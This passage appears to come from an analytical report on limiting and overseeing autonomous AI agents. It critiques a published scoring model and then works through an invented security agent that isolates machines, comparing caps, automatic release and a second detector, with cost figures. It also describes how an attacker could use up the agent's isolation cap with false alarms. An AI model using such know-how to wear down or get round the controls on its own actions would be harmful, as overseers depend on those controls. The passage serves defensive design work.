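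Srivastava and Sah's measure of A also has a problem. They score who decides, how easily a person can override the system and how quickly anyone detects a failure, then take the highest of the three scores. Any system that decides by itself scores 1, so a faster halt or a better alarm doesn't change its score, even though these improvements matter most when a deadline leaves no time for approval.

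Their Knight Capital example shows how easily such a model can look more exact than it is. They assume that errors had a 90 percent chance of causing harm and that Knight could have lost at most $500 million. From their figure of $440 million for the actual loss, they calculate that the chance of a failure was 98 percent. But one loss isn't enough to calculate a probability, and a firm whose software releases nearly always failed would have closed long before 2012. They also estimate that better oversight would have cut the loss to $74 million and better testing to $45 million. These estimates depend on numbers chosen for illustration, so they can't show whether oversight or testing would have helped Knight more.

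### A security agent with 50,000 alerts

In an invented example, a company's security agent receives 50,000 alerts a month, of which 10 are real intrusions. It can isolate a machine from the network without approval, and it wrongly does so in 0.1 percent of false alarms. That makes about 50 wrong isolations a month (49,990 × 0.001) and at most 10 right ones. At least five of every six isolations are wrong, even though the agent judges 99.9 percent of false alarms correctly, because real intrusions are so rare.

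Suppose that a wrongly isolated machine stays offline for eight hours, until its user complains and an analyst reconnects it. The company considers three limits:

- A cap lets the agent isolate no more than five machines at once.
- Automatic release reconnects a machine after one hour unless an analyst has confirmed the intrusion.
- A second signal has to agree before the agent isolates anything. It comes from a separate detector that recognizes 90 percent of real intrusions and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless machines.

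The last column of the table shows what happens if someone installs a faulty detection rule and the agent tries to isolate 2,000 harmless machines at the same time.

| Limit | Wrong isolations a month | Right isolations a month | Hours wrongly offline a month | Machines offline at once under the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | up to 10 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Cap | 50 | up to 10 | 400 | 5 |
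| Automatic release | 50 | up to 10 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Second signal | 2.5 | up to 9 | 20 | 100 |
| All three | 2.5 | up to 9 | 2.5 | 5 |

The cap makes almost no difference in an ordinary month, when on average fewer than one machine is wrongly offline at any moment. It matters in the rare event that would otherwise shut down the company. Srivastava and Sah's formula would leave out this benefit, because it evaluates each decision separately. In a real attack on 40 machines, however, the cap would leave 35 of them connected until a person raised it. An attacker could also use up the cap by setting off five false alarms before the real attack, so the agent should alert an analyst as soon as it reaches the cap.

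Automatic release makes each mistake much less harmful, though it doesn't prevent any. It also reconnects a real intruder if no analyst looks at the case within the hour, which makes it risky at night in a company without a night shift. And it weakens the cap of five machines at a time, because a faulty rule could disconnect another five every hour, or 120 in a day. The company would need a daily limit as well.

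The second signal is the only one of the three that makes the agent's decisions more accurate. If the first detector caught every intrusion, adding the second signal would raise the share of correct isolations from 17 percent to at least 78 percent. The second detector is mediocre, and on its own it would isolate about 2,500 harmless machines a month. It works well here because it checks only the 60 cases that the first detector flagged. Requiring both signals would mean missing one intrusion a month and waiting for the second check before isolating a machine.

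All of this depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. Suppose both read the same log, and the second repeats 60 percent of the first one's false alarms instead of 5 percent. Wrong isolations would then fall only from 50 to 30, and just 23 percent of isolations would be right. Ghanem's ratio for shared errors, applied to these false alarms, would be 12 instead of 1. A second AI model from another company may not solve this, since Ghanem cites research in which more capable models made more similar errors. Measurements of unusual traffic taken by the network's own equipment would be a better choice, because they don't depend on how a model reads the log.

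Whether the company needs the second signal also depends on the machine. At the invented laptop costs used earlier, $200 per hour offline and $20,000 per intrusion, 50 wrong isolations would cost $80,000 a month and 10 right ones would save up to $200,000, so the agent would be worth having even without any of the limits. For servers that take orders, at $50,000 per wrong isolation and $100,000 per intrusion, the wrong isolations would cost $2.5 million and the right ones would save at most $1 million. An independent second signal would reduce the cost of wrong isolations to $125,000 and the maximum savings to $900,000.
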